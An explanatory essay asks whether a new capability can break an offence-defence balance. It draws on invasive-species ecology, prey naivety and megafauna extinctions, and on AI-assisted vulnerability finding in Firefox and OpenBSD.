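# Whether a new capability can break a balance of offence and defence

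## What a balance of offence and defence is, and what counts as breaking it

In many rivalries neither side wins. Foxes eat rabbits without eating all of them, and software makers keep fixing their programs while hackers keep breaking into them. The offence-defence balance in such a rivalry is the amount of resources a successful attack takes compared with the amount needed to prevent it. Scholars of war developed the idea, and people who study computer security, biological weapons and artificial intelligence (AI) later adopted it. Much of their interest comes from the worry that one side may gain an ability the other has never faced. The other side may then adapt, so that the rivalry continues, or it may disappear. The question is how to judge beforehand which outcome a new capability will lead to.

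The brown tree snake arrived by accident on Guam, an island in the western Pacific, shortly after the Second World War. The defenders were the island's forest birds, and the snake eliminated 10 of their 12 species (Rodda and Savidge, *Biology and impacts of Pacific island invasive species*, 2007).

The software case is still open. In April 2026 Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser that fixed 271 security flaws found by a single AI model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model's developer, Anthropic, had at first given it only to selected defenders, under a scheme described in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Until then, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, the industry had "largely fought security to a draw". Software makers did not expect to remove every flaw, so they tried to make attacks so expensive that only an attacker with a practically unlimited budget could afford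 one, and would hesitate to waste it on an ordinary target. An AI that finds flaws cheaply upsets that arrangement, but an important difference from the snake is that both sides can use the AI.

### The balance as a ratio of costs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the balance as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders, which leaves open what to measure. Political scientists have a sharper version. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, compare the forces that an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces that the defender has deployed. With the territory taken out, the definition becomes

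balance = A / D

where A is what the attacker must spend to reach a certain goal and D is what the defender must spend to prevent it. A ratio above 1 favours defence and a ratio below 1 favours offence.

Suppose a criminal gang must spend $300,000 on skilled labour to find a flaw in a software maker's program and turn it into a working attack, and the maker can prevent this for $100,000 by finding and fixing such flaws first. The ratio of the gang's cost to the maker's is 3:1. An AI tool then cuts the gang's cost to $30,000. If the maker's cost stays the same, the ratio drops to 3:10, and the maker has to spend more than three dollars for each dollar the gang spends. But if the maker also uses the tool and its cost falls to $10,000, the ratio returns to 3:1, so the balance is unchanged even though an attack costs a tenth as much as before.

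Real costs are harder to estimate, partly because most attempts fail. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a thousand runs in which Anthropic's model searched for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost under $20,000 in total and found several dozen flaws. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have picked it out in advance, so the ratio should use the total. The total still excludes what an attacker would spend on using a flaw against a real target.

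A ratio above 1 does not always prevent an attack. The usual example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. Rebecca Slayton's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Belfer Center, 2017) estimates that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. The attackers went ahead because they valued the goal at much more than the price. Slayton therefore prefers to count benefits as well as costs. Similarly, a defender can tolerate a bad ratio for a long time if it has the money and what it protects is valuable enough.

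### One balance for each attacker, defender and goal

People often speak as if a whole field had a single offence-defence balance, as when they call biology or cyberspace offence-dominant. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, a 2026 essay on the blog The Course Correct, disputes this usage by working through a quarrel between three imaginary countries. Countryland is flat, Nationplace is mountainous and Stateground has a long, exposed coast.

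| Attacker | Defender | Goal | Attacker's cost : defender's cost | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countryland | Nationplace | Half the territory | 3:1 | Defence |
| Countryland | Nationplace | All the territory | 1:1 | Neither |
| Countryland | Stateground | Invasion | 1:2 | Offence |
| Nationplace | Countryland | Half the territory | 1:6 | Offence |

The weapons are the same in every row. Nationplace can hold half its land cheaply, but its small population would be spread too thinly if it tried to hold all of it, so a more ambitious invader gets a better ratio. The ratio changes again when the two countries swap roles. If either might strike first, the essay multiplies the two ratios, 3:1 and 1:6, to get a compound balance of 1:2, which favours attack for both.

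Improving one balance can also worsen another. In the essay, Countryland walls off its borders, and the walls work against Nationplace. But Stateground has a secret stock of contagious biological weapons, which it had never dared to use for fear that the disease would spread back to its own territory, and the walls remove that fear. Because the countries are invented, the example can't show how often defences backfire like this, but it does show that we can't assume a technology is defensive in itself.

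Evidence from computer security supports the same conclusion. Slayton holds that a cyber balance makes sense only for particular operations, with particular goals, between particular adversaries. Breaking into an information system is often cheap, but damaging a machine through its computers is expensive because the attacker has to know how the machine works, and much of that knowledge is in engineers' heads. The balance depends just as much on what counts as a successful defence. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports on contests in which AI agents attacked one another's systems and defended their own. It found no statistically significant gap between attack and defence once a defence counted only if it also kept the system's services running. The paper interprets this as near-parity, though failing to find a gap is weaker evidence than a measurement showing that none exists.

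Whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage can depend on the defender alone. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which is about organisations that lag behind in security, makes the almost trivial point that an attacker who invests something has the advantage over a defender who invests nothing. It also cites a 2019 result by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe: when both sides invest little, further investment tends to help the attacker, and when both invest a lot, it tends to help the defender. The same AI-equipped gang may therefore have the advantage over a small firm with no security staff but not over a browser maker with its own security team. A claim that a capability will upset "the balance" can be checked only if it names the attacker, the defender and the goal.

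### How a balance can correct itself

A cost ratio describes a rivalry at one moment. Whether the rivalry lasts depends on what happens after one side gets ahead, and ecology has a simple model of this. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed it independently in the 1920s. Volterra wanted to explain why predatory fish had made up a larger share of Adriatic catches during the First World War, when people were fishing less.

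Let x be the number of rabbits per square kilometre and y the number of foxes. The Lotka–Volterra equations give the rate at which each number changes:

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

Rabbits multiply at a rate α per rabbit, and foxes catch them at a rate that grows with the number of meetings between the two, which is proportional to x times y. Fox numbers also grow with these meetings, because eating rabbits lets foxes breed, and shrink as foxes die or leave at a rate γ. The constant β sets how much each meeting reduces the number of rabbits, and δ sets how much it increases the number of foxes.

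Suppose α is 1.1, β is 0.4, δ is 0.1 and γ is 0.4, and start with 10 rabbits and 10 foxes. Rabbit numbers then change at a rate of 11 − 40 = −29, and fox numbers at 10 − 4 = +6. But fox numbers grow only while δx is larger than γ, which here means more than 4 rabbits per square kilometre. Below that, foxes starve or breed too slowly to replace themselves, so their numbers fall. Once there are fewer than α/β = 2.75 foxes, rabbit numbers recover, fox numbers later rise too, and the cycle repeats. Falling prey numbers cut predator numbers because the predator lives on the prey.

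The model also shows the effect of a better weapon. Suppose the foxes become twice as good at catching rabbits, so that β and δ both double. The two thresholds halve, to 2 rabbits and 1.375 foxes. These are also the average numbers over a full cycle, so better hunting leaves fewer rabbits and fewer foxes on average. In the equations, no improvement in hunting, however large, ends the rivalry.

With the first set of values above, the rabbits drop to almost nothing in every cycle and recover only because the equations allow a tiny fraction of a rabbit to breed. In a real population, a cold winter or bad luck would kill the last few. The model also leaves out other food for the foxes, hiding places for the rabbits, and evolution in both species. Numbers of lynx and snowshoe hare in Canada do rise and fall roughly as they do in the model, so the correction is real, but it happens only under conditions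 similar to the model's.

### Shocks, costlier balances and broken ones

A new capability can therefore lead to three quite different outcomes, and arguments about AI often run them together.

A temporary shock is a spell of heavy losses after which both sides return to roughly where they were. According to *Engineering Within Ecological Constraints* (1996), ecologists have traditionally measured how well a system copes with a disturbance like this by how strongly it resists and how fast it returns to equilibrium.

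In a costlier new balance, both sides survive, but the defender keeps spending or losing more than before. The brown tree snake has also produced one of these. The US government inspects cargo from Guam to keep the snake off other Pacific islands, and Rodda and Savidge put the cost at several million dollars a year. The birds on those islands survive, but protecting them now takes money that nobody had to spend before.

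A balance is broken when a change leaves one side gone or permanently subdued, as happened to most of Guam's forest birds. The relevant measure is what the ecologist C. S. Holling called resilience, the amount of disturbance a system can absorb without changing state. Gunderson (2000) distinguishes this from stability near an equilibrium. A population that swings wildly from year to year may still survive large disturbances. A population may also hold steady for centuries and then collapse when the first new predator arrives.

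The size of the initial shock is therefore a poor guide to the outcome. Firefox's security fixes ran at 20 to 30 a month through 2025 and reached 423 in April 2026, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. That is a large shock, but defenders found and fixed these flaws, and an attacker usually has to chain several of them to take over the browser.

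Carlini and colleagues expect a transition that may be "tumultuous", followed by a new equilibrium that favours defenders. Mozilla expects defenders to win decisively, because it thinks the flaws in a program like Firefox are finite and makers will soon be able to find them all. If Mozilla is right, the balance will break in the defenders' favour. Anthropic sells the model and Mozilla worked with it on the search, so neither is a disinterested observer, but events can test both forecasts.

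### Co-evolution, newcomers and what to check

Long-standing rivals usually owe their balance to a shared history. Biologists speak of co-evolution when two species repeatedly adapt to each other. *Don't ask "When is it coevolution?" — ask "How is it coevolution?"* (The Molecular Ecologist, 2023) quotes the definition most of them use, from a 1980 letter by Daniel Janzen, in which a trait changes in one population in response to a trait of another, and the other population then evolves in response to that change. Hackers and software makers also adapt to each other, by learning. Security researchers had once found a way out of Firefox's sandbox, the walled-off process in which the browser runs each website, and Mozilla redesigned the part of the browser that had let them through. When the AI model later tried the same line of escape many times, Mozilla saw in its logs that the redesign had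 stopped it.

An introduced species, one that people have moved outside its natural range, arrives without that shared history. Biologists call it invasive if it spreads and does harm. Most introduced species fail to become established, and many of the rest do little damage. The puzzle, as Pearson (2024) puts it in *Biological Invasions*, is that a few introduced species badly outcompete natives that have had a very long time to adapt to the place.

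For Guam, Fritts and Rodda (1998), in *The role of introduced species in the degradation of island ecosystems*, found some support for several explanations: the snake and its prey had not evolved together, other prey was present, the snake had unusual hunting ability, and the island had its own weaknesses. These factors also made one another worse. A single island cannot show how much each factor matters elsewhere, but together they suggest what to look at before predicting that a new capability will break a balance. There are five checks, and their order matters because the first gives an estimate that the others correct.

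1. How often do newcomers of this kind do lasting damage? People remember the disasters, so a guess that starts from Guam will start too high.
2. Are the defenders naive, meaning that they have no evolved or learned response to this kind of attacker? A new species or a new tool may still attack in a familiar way.
3. Does the attacker depend on its victims? Foxes that live on rabbits decline along with them. An attacker with another source of food, or of money, can carry on until the last victim is gone.
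4. Is the new weapon really the cause of the damage? Something else may have changed at the same time, or the defenders may have been in decline already.
5. Can the defenders adapt in time? Here the speed of the losses counts for as much as the speed of the response, since a defence that would have worked is no use to a population that died out the year before.

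## Starting from how often newcomers do lasting damage

The best-known estimate of how often introduced species become pests is the tens rule, which the ecologist Mark Williamson developed in the 1980s and 1990s. Under this rule, about one in ten introduced species establishes itself, forming a self-sustaining population in the wild, and about one in ten of those becomes a pest. Any one newcomer therefore has about a 1% chance of becoming a pest.

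Williamson meant the figure as an approximation and suggested a range of 5% to 20% for each step. Because the steps multiply, the range for the whole process is much wider. At 5% per step, 1,000 introductions lead to two or three pests, and at 20% they lead to 40. The rate also depends on where the counting starts. *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining* (Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues, 2012) gives a version with an extra first step, in which only one in ten transported species gets into the wild. Counting from transport instead of release makes the rate ten times lower for the same number of pests.

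The 10% figure always had a weak basis. Jeschke and Pyšek (2018) point out in *Tens rule* that it came from no model, only from the general idea that most newcomers fail or have no significant effect. Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024) report in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* that the original analysis covered small groups of plants in Great Britain and Australia.

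### A poor fit for animals

Jeschke and colleagues collected 74 published tests of the rule. They counted a test as support if the measured rate for a step was within Williamson's range of 5% to 20%, and only 28% of the tests passed. Vertebrates fitted worst. An earlier global analysis by Jeschke (2008), in *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds*, shows how large the error can be. Applied to 1,000 introductions, its average rates give these numbers:

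| | Introduced | Established | Invasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tens rule | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Birds | 1,000 | 500 | 170 |
| Mammals | 1,000 | 790 | about 500 |

An introduced mammal was therefore about 50 times as likely to become invasive as the rule predicts. Jeschke and Pyšek later pooled 102 tests, found no support for the rule and proposed dropping it. They suggested instead a success rate of about 50% per step for vertebrates and about 25% for plants and invertebrates.

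These rates measure how often species spread, though. Jeschke and colleagues call a species invasive once it has spread substantially from where it started, which is a looser standard than requiring it to do harm.

### How many newcomers do harm

The widest count of harmful species comes from *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023), written for IPBES, an intergovernmental body that reviews the evidence on biodiversity. People have established more than 37,000 species outside their natural ranges, and studies have documented harm from about 3,500 of them, or just under 10%. Measured by harm, the second step of the tens rule is therefore roughly right on average, but the share ranges from 6% of plants to 14% of vertebrates and 22% of invertebrates.

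Roy and colleagues think these numbers are probably too low. Pfadenhauer and Bradley built a database of more than 12,000 plant species, and their estimate for plants is much higher. *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024), a summary from NE CASC, the US climate research centre they work with, puts the share of established plants that do harm at roughly 20% worldwide, with a high of 33% on tropical islands and a low of 7.2% on some mainlands. Two careful counts of the same group can differ by a factor of three, so the exact percentage deserves little weight.

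A newcomer can also establish itself easily and still do little harm. People release insects and other organisms to control weeds, and about 61% of these establish themselves, far more than the tens rule predicts. Yet *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* found that only 8.4% of the organisms released had any effect on plants other than the target, and only 0.8% had a serious one. These organisms are not typical newcomers, because people choose them to attack a particular weed, but they show that how easily a newcomer establishes itself is a poor predictor of damage.

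The damage a newcomer does depends on the place as well as the species. The sea walnut, a jellyfish-like animal that eats plankton, helped cause anchovy populations to collapse in the Black Sea, but according to Roy and colleagues it did not do the same in the Mediterranean, the Baltic or the North Sea. Some harm is also reversible. Over the past century, 88% of attempts to eradicate invasive species on 998 islands succeeded.

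### From harm to extinction

Harm ranges from a smaller harvest to the loss of a species, and most of it falls well short of a broken balance. Roy and colleagues link invasive species to 60% of recorded global extinctions of animals and plants. In most of these cases, other factors such as hunting or habitat loss also contributed. Invasive species were the only cause in 16% of recorded extinctions.

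Other lists give a smaller share. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* reports introduced species as one cause of extinction for 261 of 782 extinct animal species (about a third) and 39 of 153 extinct plant species (about a quarter). Presumably the lists differ in which extinctions they include and how readily their compilers name a cause. Invasive species are a leading cause of extinction on either list.

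Much of this damage comes from predators. In 2016 Tim Doherty and colleagues counted the species that introduced predators had helped to exterminate. Deakin University's *Invasive predators major cause of species extinctions* gives the total as 142 species (87 birds, 45 mammals and 10 reptiles), or 58% of modern extinctions in those groups. The count covers only mammalian predators, such as cats and rats, so it leaves out the snake on Guam. For birds alone, BirdLife's *Invasive alien species have been implicated in nearly half of recent bird extinctions* (2017) links invasive species of all kinds to 109 of the 156 extinctions since 1500, or 70%, although its title says "nearly half".

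Of the extinctions in which invasive species were a major cause, 90% happened on islands. Islands make up only 5.3% of the world's land, according to *Globally important islands where eradicating invasive mammals will benefit highly threatened vertebrates*. They seem to differ from mainlands mainly in what happens after a species invades, rather than in how easily it invades. Jeschke found no significant relationship between the size of an island or continent and the success of the birds and mammals that people introduced there, but local extinctions make up 9% of the documented impacts of invasive species on islands and 4% on mainlands.

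To estimate the chance that a newcomer will exterminate something, we also have to count the newcomers that exterminated nothing, which these shares leave out. Roy and colleagues attribute 1,215 documented local extinctions to at least 218 invasive species. That is about 0.6% of the 37,000 established species, or one in 170. The 218 species caused between five and six local extinctions each on average, so this kind of damage is rare but severe where it happens.

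### Competitors and predators

An introduced species that competes with native species is much less likely to exterminate them than one that eats them. The ecologists Dov Sax and Steven Gaines made this argument in a 2008 paper on islands, which The New York Times (2008) covered. New Zealand has 2,069 introduced plant species that have spread on their own, more than its number of native ones, yet only three native plants are recorded as extinct. Even if introduced plants caused all three extinctions, that is one for every 690 introduced species. According to Roy and colleagues, introduced plant species outnumber native ones on more than a quarter of islands.

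Vertebrates have suffered far greater losses, most of which Sax and Gaines attribute to introduced predators. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* also concludes that introduced predators are far more likely than introduced competitors to wipe out native species. A likely reason is that a competitor's advantage depends on local conditions. A native plant outcompeted on good soil may survive on a cliff or in a bog, but a rat can eat eggs wherever it can reach them.

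One reply is that the native plants haven't had time to die out. Ecologists speak of an extinction debt when a species is already on its way to extinction but its last members are still alive. Many trees live for centuries, so a tree species can stop reproducing and remain common for a long time. On Guam, the loss of seed-spreading birds has cut seedling establishment by 61% to 92% in the trees that depend on them, according to Island Conservation (2017), but many of the adult trees are still standing. Some newcomers also stay rare for decades and spread only when something else changes, such as the arrival of an animal that carries their seeds.

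Sax and Gaines considered this possibility and did not rule it out. Without a time limit, no evidence could count against it, because the extinctions might always come later. But biologists can check now whether native plants are failing to replace themselves. Suppose they found that New Zealand was going to lose another 27 species, nine times as many as it has lost so far. The rate would rise to one extinction for every 69 newcomers. That would be a serious loss, but the islands would still have gained far more plant species than they lost.

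### How the record misleads

Failed introductions usually leave no trace, and *Diversity of introduced terrestrial flatworms in the Iberian Peninsula* raises this as an objection to the tens rule. Missing failures can make the success rate look much higher than it is. If 1,000 species arrive and 100 establish themselves, but people notice only 100 of the 900 failures, the records show 100 successes in 200 introductions, a rate of 50% instead of 10%. Jeschke and Pyšek note that records of failures are best for birds and mammals, so missing failures probably explain less of the high rates for those animals than they would for worms or insects.

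The measured rate also depends on the length of time and the size of the area studied. Jeschke and Pyšek compare Liechtenstein with the United States, and point out that a species introduced many times to both is more likely to find somewhere suitable in the larger country. A longer period also allows more attempts. Since a species counts as established after one success, the rate per species is higher than the rate per attempt.

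Jeschke and colleagues compared earlier and later tests of six popular ideas about invasions, including the novel weapons hypothesis, and found that support had declined over time. They suggest that biologists first notice an effect in a species where it is especially strong, and then look for it in similar species. Journals may also publish evidence for a new idea more readily than evidence against it. Both habits would make a typical invader look worse than it is. But a lack of research can hide damage. Only 7% of reported impacts come from Africa, compared with 34% from the Americas, and Roy and colleagues list Africa among the regions that most need better data.

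Local losses are also easy to mistake for global ones. BirdLife writes that the snake on Guam caused the extinction of 12 native bird species, whereas Roy and colleagues name only one global extinction, the Guam flycatcher. Guam's forests are nearly empty of native birds either way, but the distinction matters a lot for a forecast, because a balance can break in one place and hold everywhere else.

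Even when a species is certainly extinct, the cause may be disputed. At least 40 Australian mammal species have died out since 1788, more than a third of the world's modern mammal extinctions. In 2025 the ecologists Wallach and Lundgren argued that there was no compelling evidence that cats and foxes were to blame. They reported that many of the mammals had disappeared from a district before the predators arrived. Woinarski, Legge and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe*, reanalysed the same data and found that every valid last record of a mammal came after cats had arrived. They found no comparable pattern for foxes, possibly because cats had already done the damage or because foxes did it too quickly to show up in the records. They also objected that the last written record of an animal in a remote desert is poor evidence of when it died out.

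Woinarski and colleagues have the better case on the timing of the cats. Timing alone doesn't prove that the cats were responsible, but the researchers also rely on other evidence, such as the survival of some mammals on islands without cats or foxes. They attribute some of the 40 extinctions to other causes. The Bramble Cay melomys, a small island rodent, died out because of climate change and flooding by the sea.

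### Which rate to start from

The right starting rate depends on the question.

| Question | Starting rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Will an introduced bird or mammal establish itself? | 50% for birds, 79% for mammals | Jeschke |
| Will an established species do harm of any kind? | About 10%, but perhaps 20% for plants | Roy and colleagues; NE CASC |
| Will an established species exterminate a native species somewhere? | At least 0.6% | Calculated from Roy and colleagues |
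| Did an invasive species contribute to a known extinction? | 60%, or about a third on another list | Roy and colleagues; *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* |

The 0.6% is the closest match for a forecast that a newcomer will break a balance. The 60% is useful only for explaining an extinction that has already happened. Once a newcomer has clearly established itself, the forecast no longer needs to include the chance of establishing. Similarly, if criminals already use a hacking tool every day, the many tools that never caught on are no longer a reason to expect little from it.

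But 0.6% is an average over plants and animals, on both islands and mainlands. The starting estimate for a predator that reaches an island should be much higher. We can't get that estimate from counts of extinctions, because they leave out the predators that arrived and drove nothing extinct.

The rate is also for a single newcomer, so the risk grows as more arrive. If 100 species establish themselves and each has an independent 0.6% chance of exterminating a native species somewhere, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰, or about 45%. Someone who predicts that each newcomer will be harmless will therefore nearly always be right, but could still fail to predict a disaster.

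## Checking whether the defenders have met anything like it before

The second check, whether the defenders are naive to this particular attacker, helps correct the starting rate of 0.6%. Moseby, Blumstein and Letnic (2015), in *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté*, point out that prey can be naive to a predator because their ancestors never lived with it or because they themselves grew up without it. An animal raised in a zoo can be naive even to a predator that its species has always lived with.

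### Levels of naivety

In 2007 the ecologists Banks and Dickman divided naivety into three levels, and later work added a fourth.

1. The prey do not recognise the predator. Raccoons in Florida's Everglades fed as usual near a life-size replica of a Burmese python, an invasive snake.
2. The prey recognise the danger but respond in the wrong way. New Zealand mudsnails living in North America hide under rocks when they smell a crayfish. Hiding there protects them from fish, but crayfish live under rocks too.
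3. The prey respond in the right way, but too weakly. European water voles have an innate fear of the introduced American mink and flee into their burrows, but a female mink is small enough to follow them in.
4. The prey overreact. They escape, but hide for so long that they lose feeding time.

The snail and vole examples come from *Predator–prey naïveté, antipredator behavior, and the ecology of predator invasions* (Sih, Bolnick and colleagues, 2010). The paper lists the voles' response as a wrong one, so the line between levels 2 and 3 is not sharp.

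Carthey and Blumstein (2018), in *Predicting Predator Recognition in a Changing World*, use the levels to predict what will happen to the prey. They expect prey at level 1 to decline, probably to extinction. They expect a rapid decline at levels 2 and 3 and a slow one at level 4, though conservation work might stop the decline at any of these three levels. They admit that the categories are somewhat subjective, so the levels rank the danger without giving a probability.

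If prey are naive enough, a few attackers can do great damage. Moseby and colleagues describe a project to return native mammals to a site in inland Australia. Staff had intensively controlled the feral cats there, but individual cats still caused the project to fail.

### How prey recognise a predator they have never met

Carthey and Blumstein first ask whether the prey have lived with this predator before, as a species or in their own lifetimes. If not, they ask whether the prey evolved alongside a similar predator. Prey that did will probably recognise the newcomer. For prey that didn't, the newcomer may still carry a general sign of danger, such as large forward-facing eyes or the sulphurous smell of digested meat. The prey should fail to recognise it only if it also lacks any such sign.

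Living with any predator seems to help. Some Australian islands have predators but no mammalian ones, and tammar wallabies there still respond to mammalian predators. On islands with no predators of any kind, the wallabies quickly lost that ability.

Sih and colleagues explain why some prey rely on general signs of danger and others on specific ones. An animal that flees from every large moving object will flee from a new predator too, but it also wastes time fleeing from harmless animals. An animal that can easily escape its usual predators does better to wait for a specific sign, such as the smell of one species, but it may then ignore a new predator.

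In the Everglades experiment, McKee, Hart and colleagues (*Navigating new threats*, 2025) compared two explanations of naivety, isolation and unfamiliarity. They put out food near replicas of a python, a rattlesnake and a coyote, and measured how much the animals left uneaten, since a frightened animal gives up sooner. Cotton rats left more food near all three replicas than near an unfamiliar harmless object. Raccoons, which have a different history with snakes, left more only near the coyote. Isolation cannot explain this difference, because both species live on the mainland, but past experience can. The result also matched the pattern of declines in the areas that pythons have invaded. Because a replica doesn't move or hunt, the experiment tested only whether the animals recognised a predator.

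### Do introduced predators do more damage?

Paolucci, MacIsaac and Ricciardi (2013), in *Origin matters*, pooled 62 studies of how introduced and native animals affect the native species they eat, including plants. They measured the effect as

R = ln(prey numbers with the consumer / prey numbers without it)

where a consumer is a predator or a plant-eater. If prey numbers are half as high where the consumer is present, R is ln(0.5), or about −0.7. The average effect of introduced consumers was 2.4 times that of native ones. On continents, R averaged −0.895 for introduced consumers and −0.315 for native ones. Converted back into numbers, prey stood at about 41% of their usual level with an introduced consumer and 73% with a native one.

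For introduced consumers, the averages by habitat were:

| Habitat | Results | Average R | Prey numbers compared with no consumer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh water | 22 | −1.437 | 24% |
| Land | 19 | −1.044 | 35% |
| Sea | 3 | −0.481 | 62% |

Paolucci and colleagues also expected islands and fresh waters, whose species are more isolated, to suffer more than continents and seas. They found no statistically significant difference between habitats, though three results are too few to show much about the sea. The finding is surprising because most extinctions caused by invasive species happen on islands. One possible explanation is that island populations are small and have no neighbours to replace them, so the same proportional loss is more likely to wipe them out.

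Paolucci and colleagues think naivety explains the extra damage, but they counted prey and did not observe how prey behaved. Introduced predators might do more damage because there are more of them. Only three of the studies compared introduced and native consumers in the same place. When the analysis used experiments alone, the difference in damage shrank and was no longer significant.

### Do prey fail to recognise them?

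Studies of behaviour test naivety more directly, and their results are mixed. *Global determinants of prey naiveté to exotic predators* (Anton, Geraldi and colleagues, 2020) combined 40 studies from 47 sites. Prey were naive to introduced predators in fresh water and in the sea, but not on land. They were most naive to predators with no native relative in the same genus. Naivety wore off over about 200 generations.

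*Using effect size benchmarks to assess when alien impacts are actually alien* summarises one explanation for the habitat difference, from the ecologists Cox and Lima. They argue that species on land and in the sea have often moved between regions in the past, so prey there have met many kinds of predator, while freshwater prey have met fewer. This fits what Anton and colleagues found in fresh water, but not what they found in the sea.

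On land, several other analyses agree with theirs. Banks, Carthey and Bytheway (2018), in *Australian native mammals recognize and respond to alien predators*, examined 94 responses and found that the mammals recognised introduced predators. Wooster (2024), in *Prey responses to foxes are not determined by nativeness*, exposed small desert mammals to the scent of red foxes. The mammals became similarly vigilant in Australia, where people introduced foxes in the 19th century, and in North America and Israel, where foxes are native.

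The strongest challenge to the idea of naive prey is Wallach, Ramp and colleagues (2022), in *Savviness of prey to introduced predators*. They pooled 134 experiments from 26 studies, covering 36 species of small mammal and the scents of 18 predators. Their measure was Hedges' g:

g = (average wariness with predator scent − average with a control scent) / standard deviation

Suppose rodents leave 10 seeds on an ordinary tray and 13 on one that smells of a predator, and the standard deviation is 5 seeds. The effect size g is then 3/5, or 0.6, which is medium to large. In the real data, g was 0.6 for both introduced and native predators. It did not detectably depend on how closely the introduced predator was related to the nearest native one, or on the number of generations since its introduction.

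Wallach and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support the idea that prey need long co-evolution with a predator to cope with it. But they deliberately chose prey that already lived alongside the predator, so every population in the analysis had survived first contact. The most naive populations may have died out before anyone could test them, and most of the species tested were not threatened. The estimates for kinship were also so imprecise that there could be a real effect in either direction.

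Wariness also doesn't guarantee safety. A water vole that flees into its burrow would score well on such a test, but the mink would still catch it. Equal wariness is therefore compatible with the greater damage that Paolucci and colleagues found. These studies are good evidence that surviving land mammals usually recognise introduced predators, but much weaker evidence about the first few years after a predator arrives, which matter most for a forecast.

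### The spread of people

The largest test of naivety is what happened to large animals as people spread around the world. In Africa these animals evolved alongside hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, and had millions of years to adapt as hominins slowly became better hunters. In Australia and the Americas, the first hominins they met were already skilled hunters. Barnosky and colleagues, in *Assessing the Causes of Late Pleistocene Extinctions on the Continents* (2004), give approximate losses for genera of mammals weighing more than 44 kilograms:

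| Region | Hominins before modern humans | Genera lost |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | For millions of years | 18% |
| Eurasia | For more than a million years | 36% |
| North America | None | 72% |
| South America | None | 83% |
| Australia | None | 88% |

Extinctions were heavier in regions where animals had less experience of hominins. New Zealand is the most recent large case. It had nine species of moa, flightless birds the largest of which weighed over 200 kilograms, and their main predator was an eagle. Polynesian settlers arrived in the late 13th century, and all nine species were extinct within about two centuries.

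The main rival explanation is climate. Many of the American losses came near the end of the last ice age, when temperatures changed sharply. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021) used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains to estimate animal and human numbers in North America, and found that the animals' decline tracked temperature rather than human population. But the number of remains that survive and get dated is only a rough guide to how many animals were alive. Most of the lost genera had also survived earlier swings in climate.

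Worldwide comparisons mostly suggest that people were the main cause of the extinctions, though climate probably added to the losses in some places. Lemoine, Buitenwerf and Svenning (2023) found that the spread of modern humans explained the pattern of extinctions better than climate change did. Climate is an especially poor explanation for the moa's extinction. Allentoft and colleagues (2014) examined DNA from 281 of the birds and found no sign of a decline in the last few thousand years before people arrived.

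It is harder to show that people did so much damage because the animals were naive. Large animals breed slowly, so even wary ones can die out. If a population can grow by at most 5% a year and hunters kill 7%, it shrinks by 2% a year, and 10,000 animals become 100 in about 230 years. Slow breeding alone cannot explain why Africa kept so many of its large animals, because elephants and rhinos breed slowly too. But Africa differed in other ways. For example, human diseases had also evolved there and may have kept hunters' numbers down. In New Zealand, settlers also burned forest and brought dogs and rats. The pattern is consistent with experience protecting the animals, but nobody can now observe how moa reacted when they first met hunters.

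### Foreign attackers that are not novel

A newcomer from another continent can still be familiar to the defenders if it resembles something they have lived with. *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?* reports that mainland bandicoots, which are small Australian marsupials, avoid domestic dogs, while island bandicoots do not recognise them as a threat. The mainland animals had lived with dingoes, close relatives of dogs.

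Invasive plants can also resemble their new neighbours. In a 2025 paper in *Ecology*, Jason Fridley and colleagues compared the leaves of 27 invasive plants with those of native plants in France, Japan and the United States. They sampled each invader both where it was native and where it had invaded. Northern Woodlands' *Invasive Plants Mirror the Leaf Traits of Native Species* describes the nine traits they measured, such as toxins, fibre and protein content, all linked to defence against plant-eating animals. For seven of the nine, the invaders' leaves had shifted from their values at home to match the local plants. Where the natives had tough leaves, for example, the invaders' leaves tended to be tough too.

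These invasive plants had leaf defences that were mostly ordinary for the place, so they didn't need unusual ones to succeed. The study did not test every way a plant can harm its neighbours, so some of the 27 may still be novel in other respects. The shift also means that measuring a plant in its home range could have overstated how unusual it would be after it settled elsewhere.

Being new can even be a handicap. Sih and colleagues note that an introduced predator is also naive about its new prey and enemies, which may be why many introductions fail. They expect the most dangerous newcomer to come from a community much like the one it invades, where the prey are familiar to it but have no experience of a predator like it.

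### Origin, kinship or working defences

To forecast a newcomer's effect, we need a measure of its novelty to the defenders. The simplest is its origin, which is usually on record. Introduced consumers do more damage on average, but origin can mislead in both directions. Australian mammals respond to foxes, which are foreign, while North American moose that had lived for decades without wolves, a native predator, were less responsive to them and easier to catch when the wolves returned.

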